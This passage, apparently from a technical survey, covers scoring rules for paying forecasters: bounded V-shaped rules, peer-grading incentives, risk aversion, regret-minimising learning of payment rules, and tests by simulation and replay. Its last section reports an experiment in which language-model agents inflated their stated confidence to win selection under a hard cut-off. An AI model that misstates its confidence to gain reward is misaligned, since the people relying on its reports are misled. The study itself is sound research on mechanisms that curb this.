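The rule with the lowest index has, for beliefs of at least ½, a curvature proportional to

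b^(ℓ/(ℓ+4)) × (1 − b)^((ℓ−8)/(ℓ+4))

and the mirror image of this below ½. For squared error that is b^(1/3)/(1 − b), which rises steeply towards the ends. At a belief of 0.5, the optimal rule's curvature is about 15, compared with 21 for the logarithmic rule and 24 for the quadratic. At 0.95 the figures are 181, 109 and 24. Curvature near the ends is cheap, because it raises the expected pay only for coins that are still more lopsided. A learner who mainly fears large errors (a high ℓ) should move curvature back towards the middle, where estimates vary most.

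The next table divides the optimal rule's typical error by that of each standard rule, so 1 is best. The "hs" rule scores −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It comes from a proof about randomised algorithms.

| Rule | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 | ℓ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| Logarithmic | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.982 |
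| Quadratic | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.984 |

The quadratic rule is not the best choice even for minimising squared error. Small differences in error between rules become larger differences in payment, because the typical error falls only with the fourth root of the payment scale. To match the optimal rule on squared error, a learner would have to pay about 25% more under the quadratic rule and 4% more under the logarithmic rule. On absolute error (ℓ = 1), it would have to pay nearly 50% more under the quadratic rule.

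The comparison holds the average payment fixed but doesn't account for extreme payments. Neither the logarithmic rule nor the optimal rule for any ℓ up to 2 limits how much a forecaster can lose. Even under the quadratic rule on this scale, she can lose 9, though she can expect to earn at most about 1. Few pollsters would sign a contract with that risk, and a teacher can't give a student a negative grade.

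### One piece of work and a bounded payment

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) require every payment to lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster chooses only whether to work, and they look for the rule under which working raises her expected payment the most. If any rule within those limits can get her to work, this one does.

For a single question the answer is a V with its point at the prior, the belief she holds before doing any work. Take the forecaster who starts at 0.8. In effect, the optimal rule offers her two bets:

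- If she reports less than 0.8, she gets 1 if the outcome is 0.
- If she reports more than 0.8, she gets 0.25 if the outcome is 1.

At a belief of 0.8, both bets are worth 0.2, so without research she has no reason to prefer either. If research moves her to 0.7, the first bet is worth 0.3, and if it moves her to 0.9, the second is worth 0.225. Research therefore adds 0.0625 on average, compared with 0.01 under the quadratic rule and nothing under the V with its point at 0.5.

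No bounded rule does better, because any convex curve can be replaced with two straight lines that join its height at the prior to its heights at the two ends. The curve never rises above these lines, so the replacement makes every new belief worth at least as much. Li and colleagues show that the straightened curve stays within the payment limits. The designer needs to know the prior but not how informative the research is.

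The quadratic rule does worst relative to the best rule when research is weak. If the best rule makes the work worth v, the quadratic rule guarantees only v². One flip of the practice coin moves the belief from ½ to ⅓ or ⅔, which is worth 1/6 under the V and 1/36 under the quadratic rule. Research that moves it from 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51 is worth 0.01 under the V and 0.0001 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove that no rule designed without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32v², so most of the V's advantage comes from knowing the prior and therefore where to put its point.

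One weakness of the V is that it is only weakly truthful, because all reports on the same side of the point earn the same payment. Mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this. An expert who also cares about its share under WSU has a strict reason to be honest even without this change.

The V's other weakness, which is harder to remove, is that it pays only for work that might move the forecaster's belief across its point. After four heads in a row from the practice coin, her belief is 5/6, and even a tail would leave it at 5/7. A V with its point at 0.5 therefore pays nothing for the next flip by itself, while the quadratic rule still pays 0.0028 for it. A learner who wants to know whether a probability is 80% or 90% needs a curve that bends throughout.

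The V can still be best when effort is spread over time. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) proves that a suitable V induces the most effort from a forecaster who keeps searching for a discovery that would settle the question. There is nothing to refine in that setting, because she becomes certain as soon as the discovery arrives.

### Grading the peer reviewers

Li and colleagues took up the problem after standard scoring rules failed in peer grading, where students review each other's work. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the quadratic rule had given reviewers too little reason to make an effort.

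Each student reads one submission and states, for every item on a marking list, the probability that the submission satisfies it. For a proof by induction, the items might be whether it has a base case and whether the induction hypothesis is clear. The teaching staff mark the same submission, and a scoring rule compares the student's probabilities with the staff's marks. A student who doesn't read the submission can report the class average for each item.

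The natural method is to score each item separately and add the scores. Suppose there are ten items, each with a prior of ½, and a careful reading has an independent 10% chance of settling each one. The maximum total score is 1, so each item can contribute at most 0.1. Reading raises the expected total score by 0.05 if each item is scored with its own V, and by 0.025 if each is scored with the quadratic rule.

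Li and colleagues propose the max-over-separate rule, which scores the student on only one item, the one with the highest expected score under the student's stated probabilities. The whole score depends on that item, and a careful reading has a 65% chance of settling at least one item, so reading raises the expected score by about 0.33. A student who will read only for an expected gain of at least 0.2 would read under this rule but not under either of the others.

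The rule is optimal when the possible new beliefs are spread symmetrically around the prior. Otherwise it provides at least one eighth of the best possible incentive, even if the items are correlated. With separate scoring, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of items. Students could also name the item they want to be scored on and give a probability only for that item.

The rule rewards students most for spotting mistakes that few of their classmates make. Suppose more than half of the class's submissions satisfy an item, a fraction μ, and a student who has read one submission thinks it satisfies the item with a lower probability r. The student expects to gain (μ − r)/(2μ) over someone who didn't read it. For example, if 90% of submissions include a base case, 60% have a clear hypothesis, and the student thinks this one has a 30% chance of satisfying each, the expected gain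 is 0.33 when scored on the base case and 0.25 when scored on the hypothesis.

The instructor needs the class averages but can estimate them from other submissions. An error of ε in the averages reduces the incentive by at most 3ε. With 100 marked submissions, the typical error for an item is at most 0.05, so the loss is at most about 0.15, which is substantial when the incentive cannot exceed 0.5. If the staff mark only a random half of the reviewed submissions, the incentive halves. Li and colleagues work out the theory of this remedy but don't test it on a class.

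#### Work that students can divide up

Reading a short proof may be a single decision, but checking ten homework answers involves several. A student paid for the best of ten items could find one clear mistake and stop. Hartline and colleagues let the student choose which tasks to work on.

Suppose working on a task costs the forecaster c and reveals the answer with probability p. Otherwise, the two possible answers look equally likely. The cheapest rule that makes the forecaster willing to work pays c/p for "don't know", 2c/p for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Guessing without working then earns the same on average as saying "don't know", and working raises the average payment by c, which just covers its cost. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the instructor must be able to pay up to 0.4. Three such tasks scored separately would require up to 1.2, which is over the limit of 1, although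 the work costs only 0.3 in total.

Hartline and colleagues therefore link tasks in two ways. One rule adds up the separate scores and cuts off the total at the limits. The other gives full marks for getting enough answers right and zero otherwise. Finding the exact best set of tasks is computationally hard, but the better of these two rules always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible value. The guarantee still holds if the student does the tasks one at a time and decides after each whether to continue.

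### When the designer knows less

Each of these rules relies on the designer knowing something about the forecaster, and later work has dropped these assumptions one or two at a time.

#### Unknown information

Chen and Yu assume that the designer knows only a set of possible kinds of research, and choose the rule whose information gain is largest in the worst case. They limit the expected payment rather than each individual payment, so the logarithmic rule is allowed. When the set is finite, a computer can find the best rule efficiently, and that rule's curve consists of straight pieces.

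When a forecaster can go on collecting data indefinitely, the familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules reappear. Suppose all we know is that each new piece of data moves beliefs by at least some minimum amount, whatever the starting belief. The incentive to collect more is then weakest where the curve bends least, so the best smooth curve has the same curvature everywhere, which gives the quadratic rule. With the practice coin, a flip moves beliefs less when they are already near 0 or 1, so the curve has to bend more there. Its curvature at belief b is proportional to 1/(b(1 − b)), which gives the logarithmic rule.

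On the common scale used for the index, and with c = 0.001, the logarithmic rule leads the forecaster to flip any coin roughly 50 times. The quadratic rule leads to about as many flips for a fair coin, but only 30 for one that lands heads 10% of the time.

#### Risk aversion

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how caution distorts reports. Suppose an analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 × (1 − loss). An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. An analyst who is cautious enough will instead report 50%, which earns 75 for certain.

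If the designer knows the analyst's attitude to risk, the designer can correct for it by choosing payments whose *utilities* form a proper score. Liu and Saona do this for exponential utility, −exp(−θ × payment), where a higher θ means a more cautious analyst. With two outcomes, the best bounded rule still has a single kink at the prior, and its payments depend only on the prior and θ.

Mild caution can make research more valuable to an analyst, though strong caution can make it less so. Suppose research moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and the analyst is paid 1 for calling the right outcome. The research is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral analyst, 0.263 to one with caution θ = 0.69, and about 0.14 to one with θ = 5. A mildly cautious analyst values it more because it makes the payment safer as well as larger on average. A very cautious analyst thinks mainly about the chance of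 getting nothing, which research can't remove.

If the designer doesn't know θ, they can use ordinary payments to learn only which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely. Liu and Saona prove this for exponential utility and credit Nicolas Lambert with a similar, broader result. Lambert also showed that the designer can avoid this limitation by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as the ELF contest does.

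#### Forecasts of a quantity

A fixed prize also works when the forecast is a number, such as a vote share. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) studies a forecaster who chooses how precise an estimate to acquire, and a learner who has a fixed budget and no other use for the money. It shows that paying the whole budget if the estimate lands within some distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise, is optimal under a condition on the shape of the estimate's errors, which normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform errors all meet. The result holds whatever the cost of precision and whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

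If the distance is too large, a careless forecaster wins anyway, and if it is too small, a careful one usually loses. With normal errors, a little extra precision raises the chance of winning most when the distance equals one standard error of the estimate. For a pollster with a standard error of 2.5 points, that means a distance of 2.5 points and a win about 68% of the time. This payment is simple, but the learner gets only a single number, with no statement of how uncertain it is.

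#### Unknown costs

The same V is best at every cost of effort, so the designer can choose it without knowing the forecaster's cost. But without knowing that cost, the designer can't tell whether the payment will be enough, or how far to scale it down if the forecaster would work for less. Li and colleagues describe follow-up work in which the learner offers a menu of V-shaped rules, and forecasters with different costs choose different ones. Hartline and colleagues leave private costs as an open problem when there are several tasks at once, though they expect costs to vary from student to student. A learner who deals with the same forecasters repeatedly can also vary the payment and watch how they respond.

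## Learning the payment rule over repeated rounds

A learner who sets a payment only once, without knowing the forecaster's costs, has to allow for high costs. The rule Liu and Saona design for this case therefore overpays a forecaster whose costs are low. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm for learning a better scoring rule over repeated rounds with the same forecaster.

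### The repeated game

Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner announces a scoring rule, which sets a payment of zero or more for every combination of report and outcome.
2. The forecaster chooses one of J kinds of research and bears its cost. The learner sees which kind she chose but not what it cost her.
3. Her research produces one of C possible findings, from which she forms a belief.
4. She reports a belief, which may or may not be her own.
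5. The learner uses the report to make a decision.
6. The outcome becomes known. The learner gets the benefit of its decision and pays the forecaster.

Chen and colleagues consider a portfolio manager (the learner) who pays an analyst (the forecaster) to study a company. The forecaster knows what each kind of research costs and how often it leads to each finding, while the learner knows neither. The forecaster maximises her expected payment minus her cost in the current round.

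The learner can use only proper scoring rules without doing any worse. The revelation principle failed for weighting rules under absolute loss because the learner had to forecast the weighted average of the reports. Here it can make any decision after any report, so it can respond to a true report with the decision it would have made after a false one.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and the forecaster can either guess or make one trial observation, which costs her $100 and moves her belief to 1/3 or 2/3. The observation improves the learner's decision by $1,000 on average. The learner pays a bonus if the outcome she called more likely occurs. She wins the bonus half the time by guessing and two thirds of the time after an observation, so she works if a sixth of the bonus covers her cost, which requires a bonus of at least $600. With a $600 bonus, she receives $400 on average and the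 learner keeps the other $600 of the improvement. No rule without negative payments can make her work for a lower average payment.

If the learner offers $590 instead, she guesses and still collects $295 on average, and the learner gets nothing. Offering $10 too little lowers the learner's profit by $895, while offering $10 too much lowers it by about $7. This sudden drop makes learning hard because the learner can't locate it without risking an offer that is too low.

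### Regret against the best payment rule

Chen and colleagues measure the learner against the best fixed payment rule:

regret = T × (expected profit per round under the best fixed rule) − (the learner's total expected profit)

Profit is the benefit of the learner's decisions minus the payments. A learner that pays nothing gets only guesses, and its regret against the best expert is zero, as in the earlier case where every expert idled. Its regret against the best payment rule is $600 a round, or $6 million over 10,000 rounds, because this benchmark includes the work experts would have done under a better rule.

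The learner's regret here is a form of policy regret, which no learner can keep low against an opponent with unlimited memory. The problem is easier in this setting because the forecaster responds only to the current payment rule, so the learner can judge a rule by trying it.

Even when regret is zero, the forecaster earns $300 after costs under the best rule, because she could have earned $300 by guessing.

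### Estimating, searching and paying a margin

The learner only has to find the $600 switch point when there is one bonus to set. With more kinds of research and more findings, the learner has many possible payment rules to choose from and must predict what the forecaster would do under untried ones. The OSRL-UCB algorithm makes these predictions from two sets of estimates.

The learner first tallies the beliefs the expert reports after each kind of research. She reports honestly because the payment rules are proper, so the tallies show what each kind of research tends to reveal. The learner can use them to estimate the average payment that any rule would give for any kind of research.

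The learner also has to estimate the differences in cost, which it does by finding payments at which the forecaster switches. If she guesses when the bonus is zero and works when it is $1,000, the learner tries $500, then $750, then $625, halving the range each time. Ten rounds locate the switch point to within a dollar. At that point she is indifferent, so the difference in her expected payments must equal the difference in her costs. If she switches at a bonus of $600, where she expects $400 if she works and $300 if she guesses, the observation must cost her $100. The learner can use this figure to predict her choice under any other rule. If she never switches directly between two kinds of research, the learner adds up the cost differences along a chain of other kinds, choosing the chain with the least uncertainty.

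For each kind of research, the algorithm then computes the highest profit consistent with the data so far, and aims for the kind with the highest estimate. This optimism is standard in bandit algorithms. If an estimate is too high, trying that kind of research produces data that lowers it.

An optimistic estimate of profit can set the forecaster's pay too low, so the learner adds a margin by mixing its chosen rule with one that it already knows will produce the intended research. Suppose the forecaster needs a $600 bonus, and the learner knows that $900 is enough but wrongly estimates that $590 is. Giving the known rule a weight of 10% raises the bonus to $621, and she does the research. If the learner had correctly estimated $600, the same mixing would have raised the bonus to $630 and cost the learner an extra $20 a round. If she still chooses something else after the mixing, the learner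 searches between the announced rule and the known one for the new switch point and updates its estimates.

In round t, the known rule gets a weight of J/t^(1/3), capped at 1. A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the weight shrinks like t^(−a), the total loss from the margin grows like T^(1−a). Estimates based on n observations have errors of about 1/√n, so the margin covers them only once n is around T^(2a), and the learner may lose about that many rounds to wrong choices first. The two losses grow at the same rate, T^(2/3), when a is 1/3.

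### The bound and what it assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

J² × C × (B/d)² × T^(2/3)

times the size of the stakes and some logarithms. Here B is the largest allowed payment, and d is the margin by which the forecaster prefers the intended research under each known rule. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear. Forecasting a vote share is therefore no harder than forecasting a winner, provided the research has equally many possible findings.

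The bound is very loose in simple cases. In the example, a $900 bonus gives a margin d of $50. If payments can go up to $1,000 and the research has two possible findings, the factors before T^(2/3) multiply to 3,200. Even ignoring the hidden constants and logarithms, the bound would rule nothing out until about four billion rounds, although a ten-round search finds the right bonus to within a dollar. Chen and colleagues don't know whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate, but they think it depends on whether a learner can always find the switch points efficiently.

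#### Seeing the work

The learner has to see which research the forecaster did. This removes much of the usual difficulty with effort, but it also means the learner could pay for the research directly. In the example, it could pay $100 for making the observation, plus a tiny proper score so that the forecaster reports honestly, instead of an average of $400. The model rules this out because payments can depend only on the report and the outcome. That restriction makes sense if the learner can tell what the forecaster did but couldn't prove it in a dispute.

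Chen and colleagues suggest that the learner can sometimes infer the research from the report. A forecaster who guesses believes 1/2, and one who makes an observation believes 1/3 or 2/3. But the simple bonus gives a forecaster who guesses no reason to report 1/2, so the learner would need a strictly proper rule. The inference also fails if another method can lead to 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, because a report of 2/3 could then come from either method. The learner would have to repeat the same payment many times and compare frequencies. Chen and colleagues say the problem remains hard in general when the learner can't see the research.

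A result about ordinary contracts gives some idea of how hard it is to learn a payment rule. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, study a learner that pays for results, receives no reports and never sees the work. If the work can have m possible results, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows like T^(m/(m+1)), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, T^(m/(m+1)) is 10,000 with two results and about 285,000 with ten. Distinguishing more results allows better contracts, but the learner needs longer to find them.

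#### Knowing some rules in advance

The learner must start with a payment rule for each kind of research that makes the forecaster strictly prefer that kind. Chen and colleagues prove that, without such rules, any algorithm can have regret proportional to T once there are at least three kinds of research and three possible beliefs. This is because the forecaster may choose the best kind only under a tiny set of rules, which the learner may never find.

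For example, suppose guessing is free and wins the bonus 50% of the time, a quick check costs $99 and wins 60% of the time, and a full study costs $200 and wins 70% of the time. The forecaster does the quick check only if the bonus is between $990 and $1,010. A learner that tried $900 and $1,100 would see the forecaster guess at the first bonus and do the full study at the second. It could soon discover the quick check by searching between those two amounts, but a rule with many separate payments can't be searched along a single line in this way.

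In some cases the learner can find suitable payment rules itself. It can try rules at random if none of the sets of rules it needs to hit is too small. It can also pay the forecaster a fraction of the learner's benefit and search over possible fractions, which works when extra spending on research has diminishing returns, as it does for the practice coin.

#### Forecasters who plan ahead

The forecaster must also care only about the current round. Otherwise she could pretend that her observation costs $150 and refuse to work for less than $900. Each refusal would cost her at most $50, because she still gets paid for guessing. Once the learner settled on $900, the forecaster would earn $500 a round after costs, compared with $300 if she had acted on her true cost.

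*Learning to Lead* (2025) drops this assumption. It studies a general game between a principal and an agent with private preferences, who may mislead the principal now to gain more later, and gives an algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Finding a good rule quickly

A learner that plans to use one payment rule for years may accept losing money during a short trial period. Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, count how many rounds it takes to find a rule whose expected profit is within ε of the best, with high probability. They still assume that the learner sees the research and knows some suitable rules. They argue that a learner can often arrange to see the research, for example by having the forecaster host an online survey on the learner's website, or by placing trusted staff among the interviewers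 in a street survey.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues can also do this, in on the order of C³J⁶/(ε³d⁶) rounds. Wang and colleagues reduce this to MJ/(ε²d²), where M, the number of different beliefs that the research can lead to, is at most J × C. Both bounds leave out logarithms and the size of the stakes. The table shows how each bound changes as the problem gets harder.

| Change | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
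|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerated error ε | 8 times as many rounds | 4 times |
| Half the margin d | 64 times | 4 times |
| Twice as many kinds of research | 64 times | Up to 4 times |

Much of the improvement comes from how the algorithm decides when to stop. Chen and colleagues' version runs for a preset number of rounds and keeps the last payment rule it used. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, OIAFC, stops as soon as its estimates for the current choice are precise enough. It also bases the margin for each kind of research on how often the learner has successfully induced that kind, rather than on how many rounds have passed.

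Wang and colleagues have a second bound, which is lower when some kinds of research are clearly worse than others. It replaces J/ε² with

1/ε² + Σ 1/Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the best profit available and the best profit from an inferior kind of research, and the sum covers all the inferior kinds. With three kinds of research, differences of 0.5 and an ε of 0.05, J/ε² is 1,200 and the new expression is 408. Nearly all of the 408 is the 1/ε² term, which remains because the learner still has to find out how little it can pay for the best research after identifying it.

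A learner with a fixed number of trial rounds can use a variant called OIAFB, which uses all the rounds and returns the rule from the one in which its estimates were most precise. The number of rounds it needs is of the same order as the bound in the table.

### Hiring several forecasters

*Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) extends the problem to a learner who hires several forecasters at once. Before each round, the learner can privately recommend a kind of research to each forecaster. An uncorrelated scoring rule pays a forecaster based on their own report and the outcome. A correlated rule can also depend on the other forecasters' reports and the learner's recommendations to each forecaster.

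Cacciamani and colleagues prove that an uncorrelated rule is not always optimal. Comparing forecasters' reports helps when they see related evidence, because one forecaster's report then shows whether another did the work.

Suppose forecasters A and B would see the same evidence if they made the $100 observation from the earlier example. The learner asks A to make it every round and, in a random one round out of ten, privately asks B as well. If both are asked and their reports match, the learner pays A $2,000 and B $200. Otherwise it pays nothing. A guess would match only half the time, so working raises A's expected pay by one tenth of $1,000, or $100, which just covers the cost. Working also raises B's expected pay by $100 when B is asked. The learner pays $220 a round on average, compared with $400 for hiring A alone under the best uncorrelated rule.

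This scheme needs a budget that allows occasional payments of $2,000. It also has a bad equilibrium in which A and B always report that the event will happen, so their reports match every time and they collect the same money without doing any research.

Comparing forecasters' reports doesn't help if their findings are independent once the outcome is known. The learner sees the outcome anyway, so B's report adds nothing about what A should have found. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that some uncorrelated rule is optimal in this case. Pollsters who interview separate random samples come close to this case, unless they all miss the same voters.

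WSU also compares experts with one another, but it doesn't use the comparison as evidence of work.

#### Learning with several forecasters

If a correlated rule doesn't make honest work an equilibrium, each forecaster's best choice depends on what the others do, and the learner can't predict how they will respond. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment only with uncorrelated rules. They assume that it starts with a suitable uncorrelated rule for each forecaster and each kind of research, and that it sees what research each forecaster does.

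The learner first uses these rules to induce every combination of research, and records the reports and outcomes. It then finds each forecaster's switch points and estimates the cost differences. Finally, it computes a nearly optimal correlated rule and uses it for the remaining rounds. To make up for errors in its estimates, it mixes the known rules and a payment that strictly rewards honest reports into this rule.

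Regret is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, but the number of combinations of forecasters' research choices grows quickly. The learner tries each combination for at least T^(2/3) rounds. In a game of a million rounds, two forecasters with two kinds of research each have four combinations, which take at least 40,000 rounds. Five forecasters with three kinds each have 243 combinations, which would take at least 2.43 million. The learner could finish this first stage only if the game lasted more than 14 million rounds. The regret bound also grows with the number of possible outcomes, unlike the bound for one forecaster.

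### Payment rules and weighting rules

| | Weighting rule | Learned payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Influence or chance of selection | Money |
| Beliefs and outcomes | Any pattern | Fixed probabilities for each kind of research |
| What the forecaster chooses | The report | The research and the report |
| Benchmark | Best single expert | Best fixed payment rule |
| Typical regret with full feedback | √T | T^(2/3) |

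The learner has more freedom when it rewards experts with money than when it rewards them with weight. It can't raise every expert's share of the weight at once, but it can pay them all more without changing how it combines their reports.

In return, the learner gives up protection against a changing world, because its tallies are useful only if the same research keeps producing the same mix of beliefs. If an adversary could choose the beliefs, as in the theory of weighting rules, last month's tallies might be useless for predicting what the forecaster would find or do today.

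No result published by December 2026 appears to combine experts who choose their effort with a learner that has low regret against the best expert for any sequence of beliefs and outcomes. The closest work covers parts of the problem in other settings.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies producers who compete for a platform's recommendations and choose how much effort to put into each piece of content. The paper proves that when the platform uses Hedge or Exp3, producers' effort falls toward zero as the learning rate does. Suppose ten producers value each round 10% less than the one before, each recommendation is worth 1, and effort x reduces a producer's payoff by x². At Hedge's usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, no producer's effort exceeds about 0.14 in any equilibrium. At the usual rate for a million rounds,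 the limit is about 0.014.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to permanently stop recommending any producer whose quality falls below a threshold. With a threshold just under 0.3 in this example, every producer works at that level until the last round, provided the game is long enough. A higher threshold could backfire, because producers might prefer to be dropped. The platform sees quality directly, but a learner that dropped forecasters after one bad round would soon lose the careful ones too. Hu and colleagues also assess their remedy by effort and users' welfare, not by regret against the best producer.

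*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves a regret bound against an adversary. In each round, the adversary sets a new worker's cost of effort, and the worker decides whether to make an effort. The learner sees only the result. Over T rounds, regret against the best fixed contract is of order T^(2/3), regardless of the number of possible results, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order.

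The number of possible results doesn't matter because the worker's choice depends on a single number, the extra pay that effort brings on average. If effort raises the chance of a good result from one half to two thirds, a $900 bonus for a good result is worth an extra $150 on average, so workers make the effort if it costs them less than $150. If the cost is unknown but never changes, regret falls to the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner searches for the cost and then pays slightly more than its estimate requires. In both cases, the learner must know from the start how effort affects the chance of each result, and the workers never report a belief.

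## Testing a design with simulations, past forecasts and language models

No theorem yet covers experts who choose both their effort and their reports while an adversary picks the outcomes, so a designer has to test how a rule performs. In a simulation, a program generates the experts' beliefs and works out what each expert would report. In a replay, the designer runs several rules on forecasts that people made in the past. In a live test, forecasters who know the rule decide how much effort to make and what to report. Only a live test can show how forecasters respond to a reward, but the other two are cheaper and can measure other things with fewer confounding factors.

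### Simulated experts

The guarantees for absolute loss describe the worst case, which differs for each scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore ran a simulation to see whether truthful rules also do better on ordinary data. Ten experts forecast 10,000 fair coin flips. Each expert is in either a good or a bad state and has a one-in-ten chance of switching after every round. An expert's belief is off by 0.2 on average in the good state and by anything from 0.5 to 1 in the bad state, so an expert in the bad state always leans toward the wrong outcome.

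The truthful rules, which used the Brier score, the spherical score and one other proper score, received the experts' beliefs. The standard rule, multiplicative weights with absolute loss, received each belief rounded to 0 or 1, because that is an expert's best report under that rule. The program computed these reports from the theory, so the simulation assumes strategic behaviour and measures only how much it harms the learner.

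After 10,000 rounds, the learner's loss was about 2% above the best expert's under the truthful rules and 15–20% above it under the standard rule. After 200,000 rounds, the gaps had narrowed to about 0.3% and 14%. The three truthful rules did about equally well, so on these data honest reports mattered more than the choice of proper score.

A short calculation gives the same 14%. Rounding raises an expert's average loss in the bad state from 0.75 to 1. In the good state it lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.08, because the belief is on the wrong side of ½ only 8% of the time. Experts spend half their time in each state, so rounding raises their average loss from 0.474 to 0.541, or 14%.

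The simulation is a weaker test of learning because all ten experts are equally accurate in the long run, so the one who finishes first is only the luckiest. By a rough calculation, a learner that kept equal weight on ten honest experts would finish within about 3% of the best one after 10,000 rounds, and within 0.6% after 200,000. A designer who wants to know how fast a rule finds good experts should simulate experts who differ in skill.

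Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated the sequence from their impossibility proof, in which an adversary exploits the scoring rule gap of a deterministic learner. The learner's losses almost exactly matched the multiples implied by the gap, and none of their experiments produced a noticeably worse result for a truthful rule. But a simulation tests only the sequences that researchers choose to run, and the longer second stage described earlier produces a worse result.

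### Replaying two football seasons

Freeman and colleagues replayed forecasts from a contest that FiveThirtyEight ran on National Football League games. Before each game, entrants saw information on both teams' past results and stated the probability that a given team would win. A public leaderboard listed the most accurate entrants. The 2018–2019 and 2019–2020 seasons each had 267 games and more than 15,000 entrants, but only 302 people forecast every game in the first season and 375 in the second.

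Freeman and colleagues drew ten random groups of forecasters from these complete records for each group size they tested. They ran every algorithm 50 times on each group and compared its quadratic loss with that of the group's best forecaster.

| Reports seen per round | Truthful rule | Compared with | Result on the same reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | WSU | Multiplicative weights | Almost identical |
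| All | WSU | Hedge | WSU worse |
| All | ELF-X | WSU | ELF-X worse, especially with many experts |
| One | WSU-UX | Exp3 | WSU-UX slightly worse |

Theoretical regret bounds are not very informative over so few games. For ten experts and 267 games, WSU's bound is about 50, while a learner that always forecast 50% would have a total loss of only 67. The replay also provided evidence about ELF-X, the lottery rule for forward-looking experts, which had no regret bound at the time. Its average regret seemed to shrink over the season, most clearly with five experts.

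Replaying past forecasts holds both reports and effort fixed, because every rule receives the same reports and the entrants had finished their research before anyone ran the algorithms. Freeman and colleagues note that the comparison ignores any misreporting that multiplicative weights might cause. It measures how much worse a truthful rule performs when nobody's behaviour changes. It can't measure the benefit of a change in behaviour, and the reason for adopting a truthful rule is that behaviour might change.

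The near-tie between WSU and multiplicative weights is unsurprising, since the two formulas produce almost the same shares from the same losses. Hedge's lead is harder to interpret, because its fast guarantee needs a learning rate too high to ensure that experts report honestly. If the entrants had known that such a rule would set their weights, they might have submitted different forecasts, and the lead might have been smaller.

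The recorded forecasts also came from entrants competing for places on a leaderboard, which can reward exaggeration. The winner of Kaggle's basketball contest openly adjusted his forecasts for that reason. The people with complete records were only about 2% of entrants and were probably unusually committed, so the data are weak evidence of how much work a typical forecaster does.

### Reported confidence under selection pressure

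Live tests are easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model repeatedly and change only the reward. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reporting this way. Six language-model agents each proposed material for 200 web-search queries, and a platform used the contributions of the two that stated the highest confidence.

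The researchers fixed each agent's contribution, its supporting evidence and its initial confidence. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three descriptions of its payoff. In the neutral version, they asked for the number again without any reward. The second version rewarded only selection, and the third added a Brier score on a matching scale.

| Payoff described to the model | Average change from neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Rose above the selection cut-off |
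|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. The neutral condition is essential because merely asking again moved the answers by 0.185 on average, so most of the 0.225 in the bottom row could be ordinary variation.

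The Brier score didn't restore honest reporting because the platform used a hard cut-off. Exaggerating by d lowers an agent's expected score by only d² but can win it a place. In this experiment a place was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so any exaggeration that won a place left the agent better off. Yet only about half of the eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cut-off.

The models may have shown some of that restraint because they hadn't worked out the payoffs. In a second experiment, they could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one. Under the same combination of rewards, 75.3% of the eligible agents crossed the cut-off. The tool may not explain the whole increase, because the models in this experiment also saw their rivals' reports.

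An older remedy deducts the value of selection from an agent's payment, which leaves only the proper score. With this deduction and the tool, the average distance from the initial confidence fell to 0.007, and 2.1% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. The mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose also credits selected agents for useful contributions and charges them for the value their selection takes away from others. Under this mechanism, the average distance was 0.014, and 0.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off.

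The extra terms help most when agents make mistakes. In a computed replay with random errors in the payoffs, the platform selected the wrong agents, or ranked them wrongly, in 18.6% of cases with the simple deduction and 11.2% with the full mechanism. Both methods require the designer to know what selection is worth. When the designer's figure was off by 5%, the platform reproduced the correct selection in about 15% of cases with the simple deduction and 46.5% with the full mechanism. A poll aggregator would have trouble estimating that value even to within 5%, because it can't see how much business a good rating brings a pollster.

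Under WSU and multiplicative weights, a small change in a report changes an expert's share only slightly, with no cut-off to cross, so these shifts shouldn't be used as estimates for those rules.

### Stakes as a measure of relative skill

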